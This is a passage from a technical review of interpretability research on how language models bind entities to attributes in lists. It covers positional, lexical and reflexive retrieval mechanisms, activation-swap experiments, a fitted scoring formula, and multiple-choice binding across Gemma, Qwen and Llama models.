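The positional mechanism is the same as the variable-binding model, and the lexical mechanism is the rival procedure, which searches the text without slot numbers. Word order explains why the model would use the reflexive mechanism, even though it seems circular to need the answer to find the answer.

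Gur-Arieh and colleagues use four pairs to illustrate how a swap can separate the three mechanisms:

| Group | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They swap the activation at the last token, so the model searches the original list with a pointer from the question about Ann.

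| What the activation holds | Value before the swap | Value after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group index | 4 | 2 | jam |
| Entity in the question | Tim | Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the answer | tea | pie | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | – | – | tea |

Ann is in the second group in the counterfactual, and the second group in the original contains jam. In the original, Ann loves ale. The counterfactual answer is pie, which also appears in the original, where it is paired with Pete.

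The main experiments used lists of 20 groups. The three mechanisms always selected three different groups, whose positions varied over the whole list. If a swap made the model pick an item at random, the answer would match any given mechanism's prediction about 5% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found clear effects of all three mechanisms in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. How much each mechanism contributes depends on where the relevant groups are in the list and where the answer is within its group.

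### When the answer comes first

In the clause "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can hold a copy of the name "Tim" as its address, so a lexical pointer containing "Tim" can retrieve "tea" when the question is what Tim loves.

It fails for the question "Who loves tea?", because "Tim" comes before "tea" and can't hold a copy of it. The box task posed the same difficulty, and there the heads got around it by passing on the place of the clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model can also pass on a pointer to the answer itself:

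1. The token "Tim" gives rise to a pointer to itself, and attention copies this pointer forward to "tea" in the list.
2. The word "tea" in the question attends to "tea" in the list and picks up the pointer.
3. The pointer moves from the question's "tea" to the last token.
4. A head uses the pointer to attend to "Tim" and fetches the name.

The results fit this account. With three entities in each group, the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer was the first of the three, and the lexical mechanism when it was the last. When the answer was in the middle, both contributed. For example, the question "What music did Mary perform on the guitar?" names one entity that came before the answer and one that came after it, so both mechanisms can be used. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the experiment on 22 models and again found that the reflexive mechanism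 outweighed the lexical one for first items, and the reverse for last items.

### A pointer to the answer or the answer itself?

A simpler possible explanation for the answer "pie" is that the last token had already retrieved the word in the counterfactual run and the swap carried it over. A model could retrieve the answer even when it comes first, by copying the name "Tim" to "tea" and then to the end of the prompt, without attending to "Tim" again. The four-pair design can't distinguish this from a reflexive pointer, since both predict "pie".

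In their main test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual so that Ann loves cod, which does not appear in the original list. If the last token holds the fetched word, the swap should still produce "cod", but if it holds a pointer, the pointer has no match in the original list and the model should answer with something else. They ran this test on gemma-2-2b-it, swapping activations at the last layer before retrieval, with questions about the first item in each group, where the reflexive mechanism is strongest. The model did not give the absent word, as expected if the last token holds a pointer.

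The model can answer with a word that is absent from the list, so its failure to do so here needs an explanation other than a separate mechanism that suppresses such answers. The researchers tested this by making the same swap one layer later, when the model should already have fetched its answer. This time the model gave the counterfactual's answer, even though that word was nowhere in the original list.

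They also kept the counterfactual answer in the original list and blocked the last token from attending to it. The model no longer gave that answer after a swap at the earlier layer, but gave it every time after a swap one layer later. This complements the first test because the word was always in the list, so the result can't be due to the model suppressing absent words.

Together, these tests are good evidence that the model has to attend to the answer's token after forming the pointer, but weaker evidence about what the pointer contains. In the four-pair example, the pointer leads to "pie" even though the word is in the second group of the counterfactual and the third group of the original. A group index or token position would have led elsewhere, so the pointer must depend on something about the word "pie". This makes it more like a search term than a memory address, and holding such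 a term may not differ much from holding the answer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes an earlier step in the mechanism as having, in effect, already solved the question.

The switch from pointer to answer is sharper in some models than in others. Enouen and Galhotra used absent answers to locate the switch in models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had not studied. In Gemma-3 4B, a swap at layer 23 transfers pointers, while a swap at layer 24 transfers the answer almost every time. In Gemma-4 2B, absent answers begin to appear just after layer 24 but dominate only from layer 30. Most layers in this model attend only to nearby tokens, but every fifth layer, including layer 29, can attend to the entire prompt. This probably explains why retrieval finishes at layer 29. When the switch is this gradual, a swap partway through it would mix pointers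 with answers and make the reflexive mechanism look stronger than it is. Enouen and Galhotra chose layer 24 to limit this effect.

### Where the signals are

A pointer at the last token is useful only if tokens in the list hold a signal that matches it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked for these signals with three more swaps. In an example with two pairs, the original list puts a pen in box A and a ball in box Q. In each swap, they replaced the activation at "A" in the original with the activation at "A" in the counterfactual, and did the same for "Q".

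| Signal tested | Counterfactual list | Question in both prompts | Answer if the copied tokens hold the signal | Answer if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | Ball in Q, then pen in A | Where is the ball? | A | Q |
| Lexical | Ball in A, then pen in Q | Where is the ball? | A | Q |
| Reflexive | Ball in A, then pen in Q | What is in box Q? | pen | ball |

The positional test reverses the order of the clauses without changing what is in each box, as Prakash, Shapira and colleagues did with their drinks. "A" then carries the index 2, which is the ball's position in the original list. The lexical test keeps the boxes in order but swaps their contents, so "A" carries the word "ball" as its address. In the reflexive test, "Q" carries a pointer to the pen.

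In gemma-2-2b-it, the positional and lexical signals were present at these tokens and affected the answer in layers 12 to 19, while the reflexive signal did so in layers 6 to 12. Swaps at these tokens matched the predictions about as often as swaps at the last token.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute the earlier layers to an extra step, in which the question's tokens must collect the reflexive pointer from the list before the last token can use it. But the positional and lexical tests alter the answer's token, whose address the model needs at the final match, whereas the reflexive test alters the token that the question names. A group index at the named token would presumably also have to be there early, because the question's tokens must collect it too. The difference in layers may therefore reflect the stage of the process more than the type of signal.

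The researchers then traced how information reaches the last token by blocking attention between particular tokens in layers 11 to 16. The entity in the question, such as "medicine" in "Which box is the medicine in?", was essential.

| Attention blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| From the last token to the entity in the question | 37% |
| From the last token to that entity and to the token after it | 8% |
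| From the last token only to the token after the entity | 97% |
| From the last token to the entity, and from the token after it to the entity | 6% |

The next token apparently copies some of the information from the entity and relays it to the last token, which is why blocking only the direct path leaves 37%. The entity is its only source of this information, since cutting the next token off from the entity is as harmful as cutting the last token off from both the entity and the next token.

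Another set of interventions, which blocked attention between tokens, separated the lexical and reflexive routes. A lexical pointer is the name in the question, so the question's entity should not need to attend to the list. A reflexive pointer starts at the answer, so the question's entity must attend to the list to retrieve it. When the answer came first, accuracy fell to 6% when the researchers blocked attention in layers 8 to 12 from the question's entity to its earlier occurrence in the list and to the token after that. Blocking attention to the other entities in the same group had no effect. When the answer came last, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked attention from the question's entity to every entity in the list, at every layer. Oddly, accuracy was slightly lower, at 86%, when they blocked attention only to the correct answer.

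The drop to 6% doesn't isolate the reflexive mechanism, because the same block would also stop the question's entity from getting a group index. The 90% is more informative because the question's entity can't get a group index from the listed entities when it has no access to them. The lexical mechanism may therefore be largely sufficient by itself. But other tokens could still supply the index. Feng and Steinhardt found that the token after a name also encodes which pair the name belongs to, and this block left such tokens available.

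### Two kinds of match in the same head

Separate evidence that order and names are distinct signals comes from the queries and keys of attention heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* examined nine heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that often attend to the correct box in lists of nine objects. The method compares keys that match a query in some respect with keys that don't:

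$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k_+^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k_-^\top]$$

For order, $q$ is the query at the last token, $k_+$ is the key at the box in the same place as the object in the question, and $k_-$ is the key at a box in another place. For names, the contrast is between the box of the object in the question and the box of an object named in the question in a copy of the prompt. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions in which queries and keys tend to match. Order usually took up two or three directions in a head, and names took up nine or ten.

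The researchers swapped the keys of the correct box and another box, but only along these directions. Swapping either the order directions or the name directions moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping along random directions had a negligible effect. A single head can therefore match a box partly by its position and partly by the name of its object in the same prompt. The experiment measured attention, not the model's answers, and did not test for reflexive pointers.

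### When the pointers agree, and when one leads nowhere

In the main experiments, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the mechanisms select different groups so that they could see the effect of each. They also tested gemma-2-2b-it with two mechanisms selecting the same group. These were the positional and reflexive pointers for questions about the first item, and the positional and lexical pointers for questions about the last. The model then consistently gave the item from that group.

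In ordinary use the pointers always lead to the same answer, because they all come from the same question and the same list. This explains how the positional mechanism can become less reliable as lists grow without the change being visible in the number of errors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report in their slides that accuracy stays above 98% as lists grow.

They then tested pointers to words missing from the original. In the four-pair example, they would replace Ann in the counterfactual with Max, or pie with cod. They report that gemma-2-2b-it then used only the positional mechanism, and its answers were scattered around the group that mechanism selects. A swap one layer later again carried over the counterfactual's answer, so the model was not just avoiding words absent from the original.

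It isn't obvious why only the positional mechanism should remain. The researchers say they replaced the two words separately, and replacing Ann with Max removes what the lexical pointer refers to but leaves pie in the original list, where the reflexive pointer can still refer to it. The result makes most sense when the missing word disables the main alternative to position. For example, if the answer comes first, the lexical mechanism contributes little anyway, so removing the answer from the list leaves only the positional mechanism.

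The fallback to position also suggests another reading of Feng and Steinhardt's country swap, which seemed to show that a country's activation doesn't store its resident's name. If the activation for "Italy" held both an index and the name "Carol", a question about Alice would not match the name, and the model could fall back on the index. So the swap shows that the name isn't necessary in a list of two, though it may also be stored. Their mean interventions are harder to explain this way, because they reversed the answers without changing any stored names. In lists of two, the index evidently outweighed any names in the countries' activations.

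### How position encoding changes the mix

All nine models in the original study apply rotary position encoding in the same way at every layer. In many newer models, some layers use rotary encoding and attend only to a window of nearby tokens, while others attend to the whole prompt with a different setting or no position encoding. Enouen and Galhotra compared 13 uniform models with nine of these hybrids on lists of 20 groups. The figures below are percentages of answers after the swap, for six of the 22 models, averaged over 29 combinations of task and question.

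| Model | Position encoding | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Uniform | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B | Uniform | 33.0 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Uniform | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 |
| Command R7B | Hybrid | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 30.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Hybrid | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 14.5 | 2.4 |
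| Gemma-4 2B | Hybrid | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three in every uniform model and in none of the hybrids. However, Llama-3.1 8B and Command R7B, the closest models across the two groups, differ only slightly, and the pattern does not hold for every task.

Models from different companies differ in more than attention and position encoding, so Enouen and Galhotra also used three small models that another team had trained to differ only in those two respects. In the box task, the positional share was 17.6% with uniform encoding and full attention, and 19.4% when half of the layers attended only to nearby tokens. It fell to 10.0% when the layers with full attention had no position encoding. A probe for an item's place in the list was right 94.8%, 91.6% and 82.7% of the time, respectively, while a probe for the object in each box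 stayed near 99%. Enouen and Galhotra infer that the model has more trouble forming a group index when the layers that attend to the whole prompt lack position encoding. The probes show only that the index is harder to read, but the lower positional share in the swaps is also consistent with this inference. The uniform model still relied mainly on names in this task, with a lexical share of 56.6%, so position encoding is only one influence on how much a model uses each way of pointing to the answer.

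They expected a model that retrieves by name to confuse similar names. To test this, they hid four keys, each made of four words, in a long text and asked for the number attached to one of them. When the keys shared two words, the uniform model answered correctly 84.6% of the time, and the model without position encoding in its full-attention layers did so 57.4% of the time. The third model complicates this explanation, because it had the highest positional share of the three but scored 75.4%, below the uniform model.

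Across the 22 models, between 6.5% and 43.2% of answers after the swap were neither the original answer nor a word that any of the three mechanisms predicted. The share was close to half in two other models, RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite-4.0-H 1B, which replace most of their attention layers with other components. Enouen and Galhotra leave open whether those two models use a fourth mechanism. In the models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied, the unexplained answers tend to come from groups close to the one the positional mechanism selects.

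## What happens as the number of entities grows

In the variable-binding model, the tenth slot works exactly like the second. Transformers come close to this in lists of two pairs, because the group index usually determines the answer. To test whether the index still determines the answer in longer lists, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated their swap at the last token on lists of every length from 3 to 20 groups, using gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it.

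The positional mechanism worked well for the first and last groups at every list length, but it became weaker in the middle as the list grew. With 20 groups, the swapped index predicted the answer in only about 20% of cases in the middle of the list, compared with 5% by chance. Retrieval by name and by direct pointer had more influence there.

The same pattern appeared in all nine of their models, large and small. They tested all nine on the boxes task and on a music festival task where each person plays one kind of music on one instrument, but ran the full set of ten tasks only on the two models above. Enouen and Galhotra got comparable results when they repeated the experiment on gemma-2-2b-it. Across all tasks and list positions, 26.2% of the answers followed the group index, and 31.1% matched none of the three mechanisms.

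Many of the unmatched answers come from groups close to the one the swapped index selects. If the index selects group 10, for example, the model is more likely to answer with the word from group 9 or 11 than with the word from group 3. The 20% figure counts only exact matches, so it understates how much the index influences the answer. The index is imprecise in the middle of a long list, whereas each of the other two pointers raises the score of one group without raising its neighbors' scores.

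Tang and colleagues saw a similar blur in Gemma models when the prompt described someone removing an object from a box. The removal also made the model less likely to name objects in other boxes, depending on their positions in the list. The blur mostly disappeared when the prompt began with two worked examples, so it may depend on the task setup.

### Why the middle is harder

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspected that models have trouble giving each group a distinct index. They collected activations from lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups, then used principal component analysis and a linear probe to see how well the activations separated by the group's position in the list. The first and last groups were easy to tell apart, but the middle groups overlapped. The overlap grew with the number of groups, both at the list's tokens and at the last token.

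Lengthening a list does not make the activations at earlier items less distinct, because information flows only from left to right. The activation at the tenth item is the same whether the list stops there or goes on to twenty. Retrieval by index works well for this item when it is last, but in the longer list its activation has similar ones on both sides. The difference in retrieval must come from the additional competitors or from the pointer, which the model forms after reading the whole list. Feng and Steinhardt's results with artificial identifiers are consistent with competition between similar activations, since the model confused identifiers that were close together. The first and last items also have an advantage, because they have similar activations on only one side.

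Overlapping activations can't be the whole explanation. In one of the small models that Enouen and Galhotra probed, an item's position was easy to decode from the list's tokens, but the model still mostly retrieved by name.

Another possible cause is training on lists that are too short. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a study of small models trained on binding tasks, notes that retrieval by position tends to break when a list is longer than those in training. I would expect that failure to affect the end of the list most, since those positions are beyond the ones used in training. The models here do well at the end and badly in the middle, so their poor performance in the middle is probably a separate problem.

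### More text with the same number of entities

A list of 20 groups also takes more text than a list of three, and the length alone could have caused the change. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added sentences with nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", to lists of 3 to 19 groups until each was as long as a list of 20. Each padded list still behaved much like the unpadded list with the same number of groups, with only slight shifts, rather than like the list of 20. Within this range, the number of entities matters far more than the amount of text.

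They then tested gemma-2-2b-it on much longer versions of the box task, with filler between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time and 10,000 in total. Little changed until the text was more than about ten times its original length. After that, retrieval by name lost influence, while exact hits and near misses by the index both became slightly more common. The near misses also spread out further. At 10,000 tokens, the index had almost no effect in the first half of the list, except on the first group, but it still had some effect in the second half.

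Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models use information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. If retrieval by name weakens in long texts, the model must rely more on the index and will make the most mistakes in the middle, where the index is least precise.

The idea is plausible, but the filler test is only indirect evidence for it. The test measured where a swapped pointer leads when the mechanisms give different answers. To confirm the explanation, researchers would have to show that errors on ordinary questions increase where retrieval by name weakens. The patterns also don't quite match, because the index failed from the second group to about halfway through the list rather than around the center.

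A comparison by Enouen and Galhotra gives the idea mixed support. They tested the same three small models on 13 long-context tasks with texts of 16,000 tokens. The model that relies most on names averaged 58.3, and the model with uniform rotary encoding averaged 47.1. But on a task with several keys, only one of which was relevant, the first model scored 78.0 and the second scored 91.2. Stronger retrieval by name seems to help with some long texts and not others. The scores also don't separate gains in the middle of the text from gains elsewhere.

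The effect has other explanations. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that it is present before any training. In Chowdhury's mathematical analysis, letting each token attend only to earlier ones gives the start of the prompt extra influence on the output, and the residual connections that carry each token's vector from layer to layer do the same for the final token. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the effect to the demands of training. Some tasks require recalling things from far back and favor the start, others require recent information and favor the end, and a model trained on both does worst in between. Either account could be true alongside the mixture of pointers, because both address why a model would favor the ends of a text rather than how it gets from a question to an answer.

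The effect is also much smaller in recent large models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the one relevant document at five positions among 20 and compared accuracy at the best and worst positions. In English, the gap was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Earlier research had found a drop of more than 20 points in GPT-3.5. Most of the models were still more accurate when the document was at the start or end than in the middle, though the DeepSeek models' accuracy varied less with position when they reasoned at length before answering. Gemma-2-2b-it is a small model, so the filler results may not carry over to the largest ones.

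### Combining several causal models

Each of the three mechanisms predicts only some of the model's answers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* notes that such partial success is hard to interpret. An account that correctly predicts the results of 70% of swaps might be mostly right, or it might be misleading about how the network works.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger solve this by dividing the possible inputs among several causal models, so that only one model's intermediate variables are active for any input. They illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$. One combined model would add $x$ and $y$ first when $x$ is at most 3, add $y$ and $z$ first when $x$ is 4 to 6, and add all three at once when $x$ is larger.

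A combined model can be accurate just because it predicts very little. "Add all three at once" is always right, because it makes no prediction about intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measure a hypothesis's strength, the share of inputs that it assigns to more informative models. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (true and false)". Single causal models matched the network perfectly on no more than half of the inputs, while some combinations did so on 75% or 88%.

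Gur-Arieh and colleagues borrow the idea of combining causal models, but in their version all three mechanisms contribute to every answer, instead of each prompt being assigned to a single mechanism. The size of each mechanism's contribution depends on which group it selects.

### The formula

Their formula gives every group in the list a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

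$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\Big(\frac{i_P}{n}\Big)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

- $n$ is the number of groups, and $Y_i$ is the score (the logit) of the candidate answer in group $i$.
- $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers select.
- $\mathcal{N}$ is the height at $i$ of a bell curve (a Gaussian) with its center at $i_P$ and standard deviation $\sigma(i_P)$.
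- $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ determine how the width of the curve varies along the list.
- $w_{\text{pos}}$ is a single weight, while $w_{\text{lex}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ have a separate weight for each group.
- $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise.

A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{Y_i}/\sum_j e^{Y_j}$. The area under a bell curve is always 1, so a wider curve is also lower. A single positional weight can therefore produce a strong, precise signal at the ends of the list and a weak, blurred one in the middle.

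An example with five groups and made-up weights shows how the terms combine. Let $w_{\text{pos}} = 5$, let every lexical weight be 1.5 and every reflexive weight 1, and let $\alpha = -2$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.52$. Suppose the index selects group 3, the name selects group 1 and the direct pointer selects group 5. The width is then $\sigma(3) = -2(0.6)^2 + 2(0.6) + 0.52 = 1$.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
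|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional term | 0.27 | 1.21 | 1.99 | 1.21 | 0.27 |
| Lexical term | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflexive term | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Score $Y_i$ | 1.77 | 1.21 | 1.99 | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| Probability | 25% | 14% | 31% | 14% | 15% |

Group 3 is the most likely answer, but it gets less than a third of the probability. When the index selects group 5 and the direct pointer selects group 3, the width falls to 0.52 and group 5 gets 82% of the probability.

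To fit the real weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made 150 swaps for every combination of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ in lists of 20 groups. They averaged each combination's 150 results into one probability distribution over the 20 candidate answers, which gave $20^3 = 8{,}000$ distributions. They fitted the formula to 70% of these and split the rest between validation and testing. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers. The fitted bell curve was narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

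### How well the formula fits

They scored each prediction by its Jensen-Shannon similarity to the model's average distribution. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, with $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$ as their midpoint, this is

$$\text{JSS}(p,q) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no answers in common. In gemma-2-2b-it on the music task, the full formula averaged 0.95. A one-hot positional model, which puts all the probability on the group that the index selects, averaged 0.44. A uniform distribution over the groups averaged 0.50.

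In their slides, Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the first two scores as 95% and 44% agreement, but the scores don't measure how often the formula gets the answer right. In the five-group example, putting all the probability on group 3 would score 0.52 and a uniform guess would score about 0.98, even though only the first picks out the most likely answer. The measure gives low scores to overconfident predictions, so when the one-hot model scores below a uniform guess, this shows that its predictions are far too confident, not that the index is useless.

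The simple account treats the index as perfectly sharp and leaves out the other two mechanisms. Scores for reduced versions of the formula help separate these two faults.

| Version | Question about first item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Full formula with a one-hot positional term | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
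| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian positional term alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| One-hot positional model | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Replacing the blurred index with a sharp one while keeping the other two mechanisms lowers the average from 0.95 to 0.85. Keeping the blurred index but dropping the other two mechanisms lowers it from 0.95 to 0.76. The lexical term hardly matters when the answer is the first item in its group, and the reflexive term hardly matters when the answer is the last, as we would expect from the direction in which information flows.

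The Gaussian term alone also scores 0.69 to 0.84, much higher than the one-hot model. Much of the apparent failure of retrieval by position therefore arose because the one-hot model doesn't allow for near misses.

Some of these ablation scores may be too low. With only the lexical term, the formula scored 0.12 for first items, while a uniform guess scored 0.44. Refitting the weights should have given at least roughly 0.44, because setting the lexical weights to zero makes the formula a uniform guess. Presumably the researchers removed terms without refitting the others, or converted the scores into probabilities differently. If they didn't refit, a Gaussian term fitted by itself could score higher than the table shows.

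The full formula did about as well for gemma-2-2b-it on a sports task and for qwen2.5-7b-it on both tasks, scoring 0.92 to 0.95. The index explains more in the Qwen model, where the Gaussian term alone scored 0.77 to 0.87 and removing the reflexive term for first items lowered the score only to about 0.86.

The formula predicts averages, which can hide how the model treats individual prompts. Suppose the index selects group 10 in 150 prompts, and the model puts all its probability on the answer from group 9 in 50 of them, group 10 in another 50 and group 11 in the rest. The average is a third for each group, the same as if the model had given each group a probability of one third in every prompt. The Gaussian could therefore describe an index that is blurred within each prompt, or one that is sharp but often off by one. A score of 0.95 is compatible with either, and it doesn't mean that the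 formula can predict the answer to a particular prompt.

The test data also come from the same model, task and list length as the training data, and differ only in the combination of groups. The test shows that the formula fills in missing combinations well, but not whether weights fitted to lists of 20 would work for lists of 40.

### Accurate answers despite a weak index

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that ordinary accuracy stays above 98% in long lists. The five-group example shows how this is possible even as the index becomes less reliable. With the same made-up weights, suppose that all three pointers select group 3, as they would without a swap. Group 3's score rises from 1.99 to 4.49, and its probability from 31% to 91%. The blurred index narrows the choice to the right part of the list, and the sharper pointers identify the right group within it. The model's top answer is therefore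 correct, although the index alone would often have led to a neighboring group.

This example goes beyond the evidence for the formula, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted it to cases in which the pointers conflict. They also found that the pointers affect one another, which simple addition leaves out. When the lexical pointer selected a group near the one the index selected, the lexical signal became stronger and the positional signal weaker. When it selected a group near the reflexive pointer's, the lexical signal became weaker. These interactions seem to matter little for the average fit. Replacing the Gaussian with the positional curve measured in the model gave a score of only 0.96 to 0.98, so the additive formula was already close to the best it could do.

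## Prompt formats that strain the one-identifier account

In a long list, the group index becomes less precise, but each clause still pairs one entity with one attribute, and the two could still share an identifier. Some prompts challenge the one-identifier account more directly by changing the structure of the clause. For example, the attribute may span a whole sentence, or two verbs may share an object.

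### Changes of wording that make little difference

In the capitals task, each country comes soon after the name it belongs with. Feng and Steinhardt removed that cue in their "respectively" format, which puts both names before both countries. Bob is the nearest name to both countries in this format, so a model that attached each country to the nearest name would leave Alice without one. They repeated their swaps of single names and countries in this format, and ran similar swaps on lists of colored shapes, with clauses like "The square is green". The question gives the color and asks for the shape, so the answer comes before the color that identifies it. Factorizability held in both formats, with the new word taking over the binding of the word it replaced.

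All the clauses in these lists follow one template. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested varied wording. They wrote 12 phrasings for the box task and 12 for the music task, and picked one at random for each clause, so one object might be "stored in" its box and the next "left in" or "ended up in" another. In gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it, swaps at the last token gave the same mixture of the three mechanisms as before, so the index doesn't depend on identical wording. But the phrasings they quote all name the object before the box. Prakash and colleagues found that reversing this order in the relevant clause made LLaMA-7B's position signal almost useless, so word order may matter more than the choice of verb.

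A model could also produce the same pattern of answers with different components. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) checked for this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by finding a separate circuit for each of 17 versions of the box task. For each circuit, they kept the 5% of connections between components that they estimated affect the answer most. They then ran everything outside the circuit on a counterfactual prompt and measured how much of the model's preference for the right object remained.

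Rai and colleagues also tested each circuit on other versions of the task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the borrowed circuit did worse than that version's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain. Across 101 comparisons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuits transferred in both directions in 28, in only one direction in 70, and in neither direction in three.

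These results provide little evidence about the effect of wording. Rai and colleagues compared 51 pairs of prompt versions in the Llama model and 50 in the Qwen model. Of the 51 Llama pairs, 21 differ in the length of the list and 28 in which of eight boxes the question is about. Only one pair differs in punctuation, and one in whether the boxes have letters or colors.

Position had a large effect. In the Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first box recovered 93% of the preference on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits also fell with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighboring boxes to 0.41 for the first and eighth. The circuits for the two ends of the list were the least alike, which the mixture of three mechanisms doesn't obviously predict, since the index dominates at both ends. Perhaps different heads handle early and late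 positions.

### Multiple choice: the letter stored with its option

Feng and Steinhardt found one task in which the model seems to bind without an abstract identifier. The multiple-choice prompt gives two lettered options, "Negative" and "Positive", followed by a movie review to classify. Because the options come first, the model must bind each letter to its option before it processes the review that determines the answer. LLaMA-30b could not do the task in this order, so Feng and Steinhardt used tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions.

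| | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| First line | C: Negative | A: Negative |
| Second line | A: Positive | C: Positive |
| Answer for a negative review | C | A |

"Negative" is in the first pair in both prompts. If its activations held only the word and the first pair's identifier, copying them from the counterfactual prompt into the original would not change the model's answer from C.

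Feng and Steinhardt copied the activations at the end of each line from the counterfactual prompt into the original, starting with the last token and extending to the left. The model followed the original pairing when nothing was copied and the counterfactual one when both lines were copied in full. Copying only the last piece of the option ("ative" in "Negative") and the whitespace after it changed almost all the answers. These tokens are identical in both prompts, and only the letters before them differ, so their activations must contain information about the letter.

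Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. On their account, the option's last tokens hold both the option and its letter, and the model no longer needs the activations at the letter itself. Direct binding is closer to the variable-binding model than binding identifiers are, because both halves of the pair are in one place. However, the language model finds that place by its content instead of by a slot number.

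The experiment doesn't establish that the model stores the letter itself. Both prompts use A and C, so a pointer to "A" would also have a match in the original list, as the reflexive pointers in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments do. An identifier based on alphabetical order instead of list order would fit the result too. A counterfactual with a letter absent from the original, such as E, would help separate these possibilities, because a pointer to E would have nothing to match. The evidence also comes from a single model choosing between two options.

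Later studies put the question before the options. The model can then judge each option while reading it, and the list's tokens can record which option is right. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on four-option questions in this format. In the simplest questions, the prompt says that an object is white and then asks for its color.

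One of Wong and colleagues' swaps resembles the suffix experiment. Suppose the original lists white as option B and grey as option A, while the counterfactual lists the colors in the same order but exchanges the letters. They copied the activations at the line breaks after these two options from the counterfactual into the original. This moved the score of the counterfactual's answer, A, 102% of the way from its level in the original to its level in the counterfactual in the Llama model, and 76% of the way in the Qwen model. The colors and their places in the list had not changed, so the line breaks must have carried information about the letters. This suggests that something like direct binding also occurs when the question comes first.

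Wong and colleagues then copied only the part of each activation that a probe had linked to the option being correct. Copying it from white to white had almost no effect, since white is the right answer in both prompts. Copying it from option A to option A, which marks grey as correct in the original, moved the score of A 87% of the way in the Llama model and 45% in the Qwen model. The mark therefore seems to apply to a line of the list, and the model answers with the letter on that line.

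Wong and colleagues also studied when the letter becomes available. A probe at the line break after the final option could identify the correct option's position in the list, but when they shuffled the letters, the probe's predictions did not follow the letters. Closer to the answer, the probe tracked the letter. The researchers conclude that the model first chooses an option and then binds it to a letter. However, swapping activations along the probe's directions had a large effect only at the last token before the answer, so the model may not use the earlier signal in the form the probe reads.

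Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, also studied multiple choice with the question first. According to Wong and colleagues, Mueller's team found evidence that the model computes the right option's place in the list and uses that index to look up the letter. The model could do this and also store letters with their options, just as it combines an index with names in long lists. But in the line-break swap, looking up the letter's own token by place would have given B, and the result favored A, so an index alone can't explain it.

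### Attributes as long as a sentence

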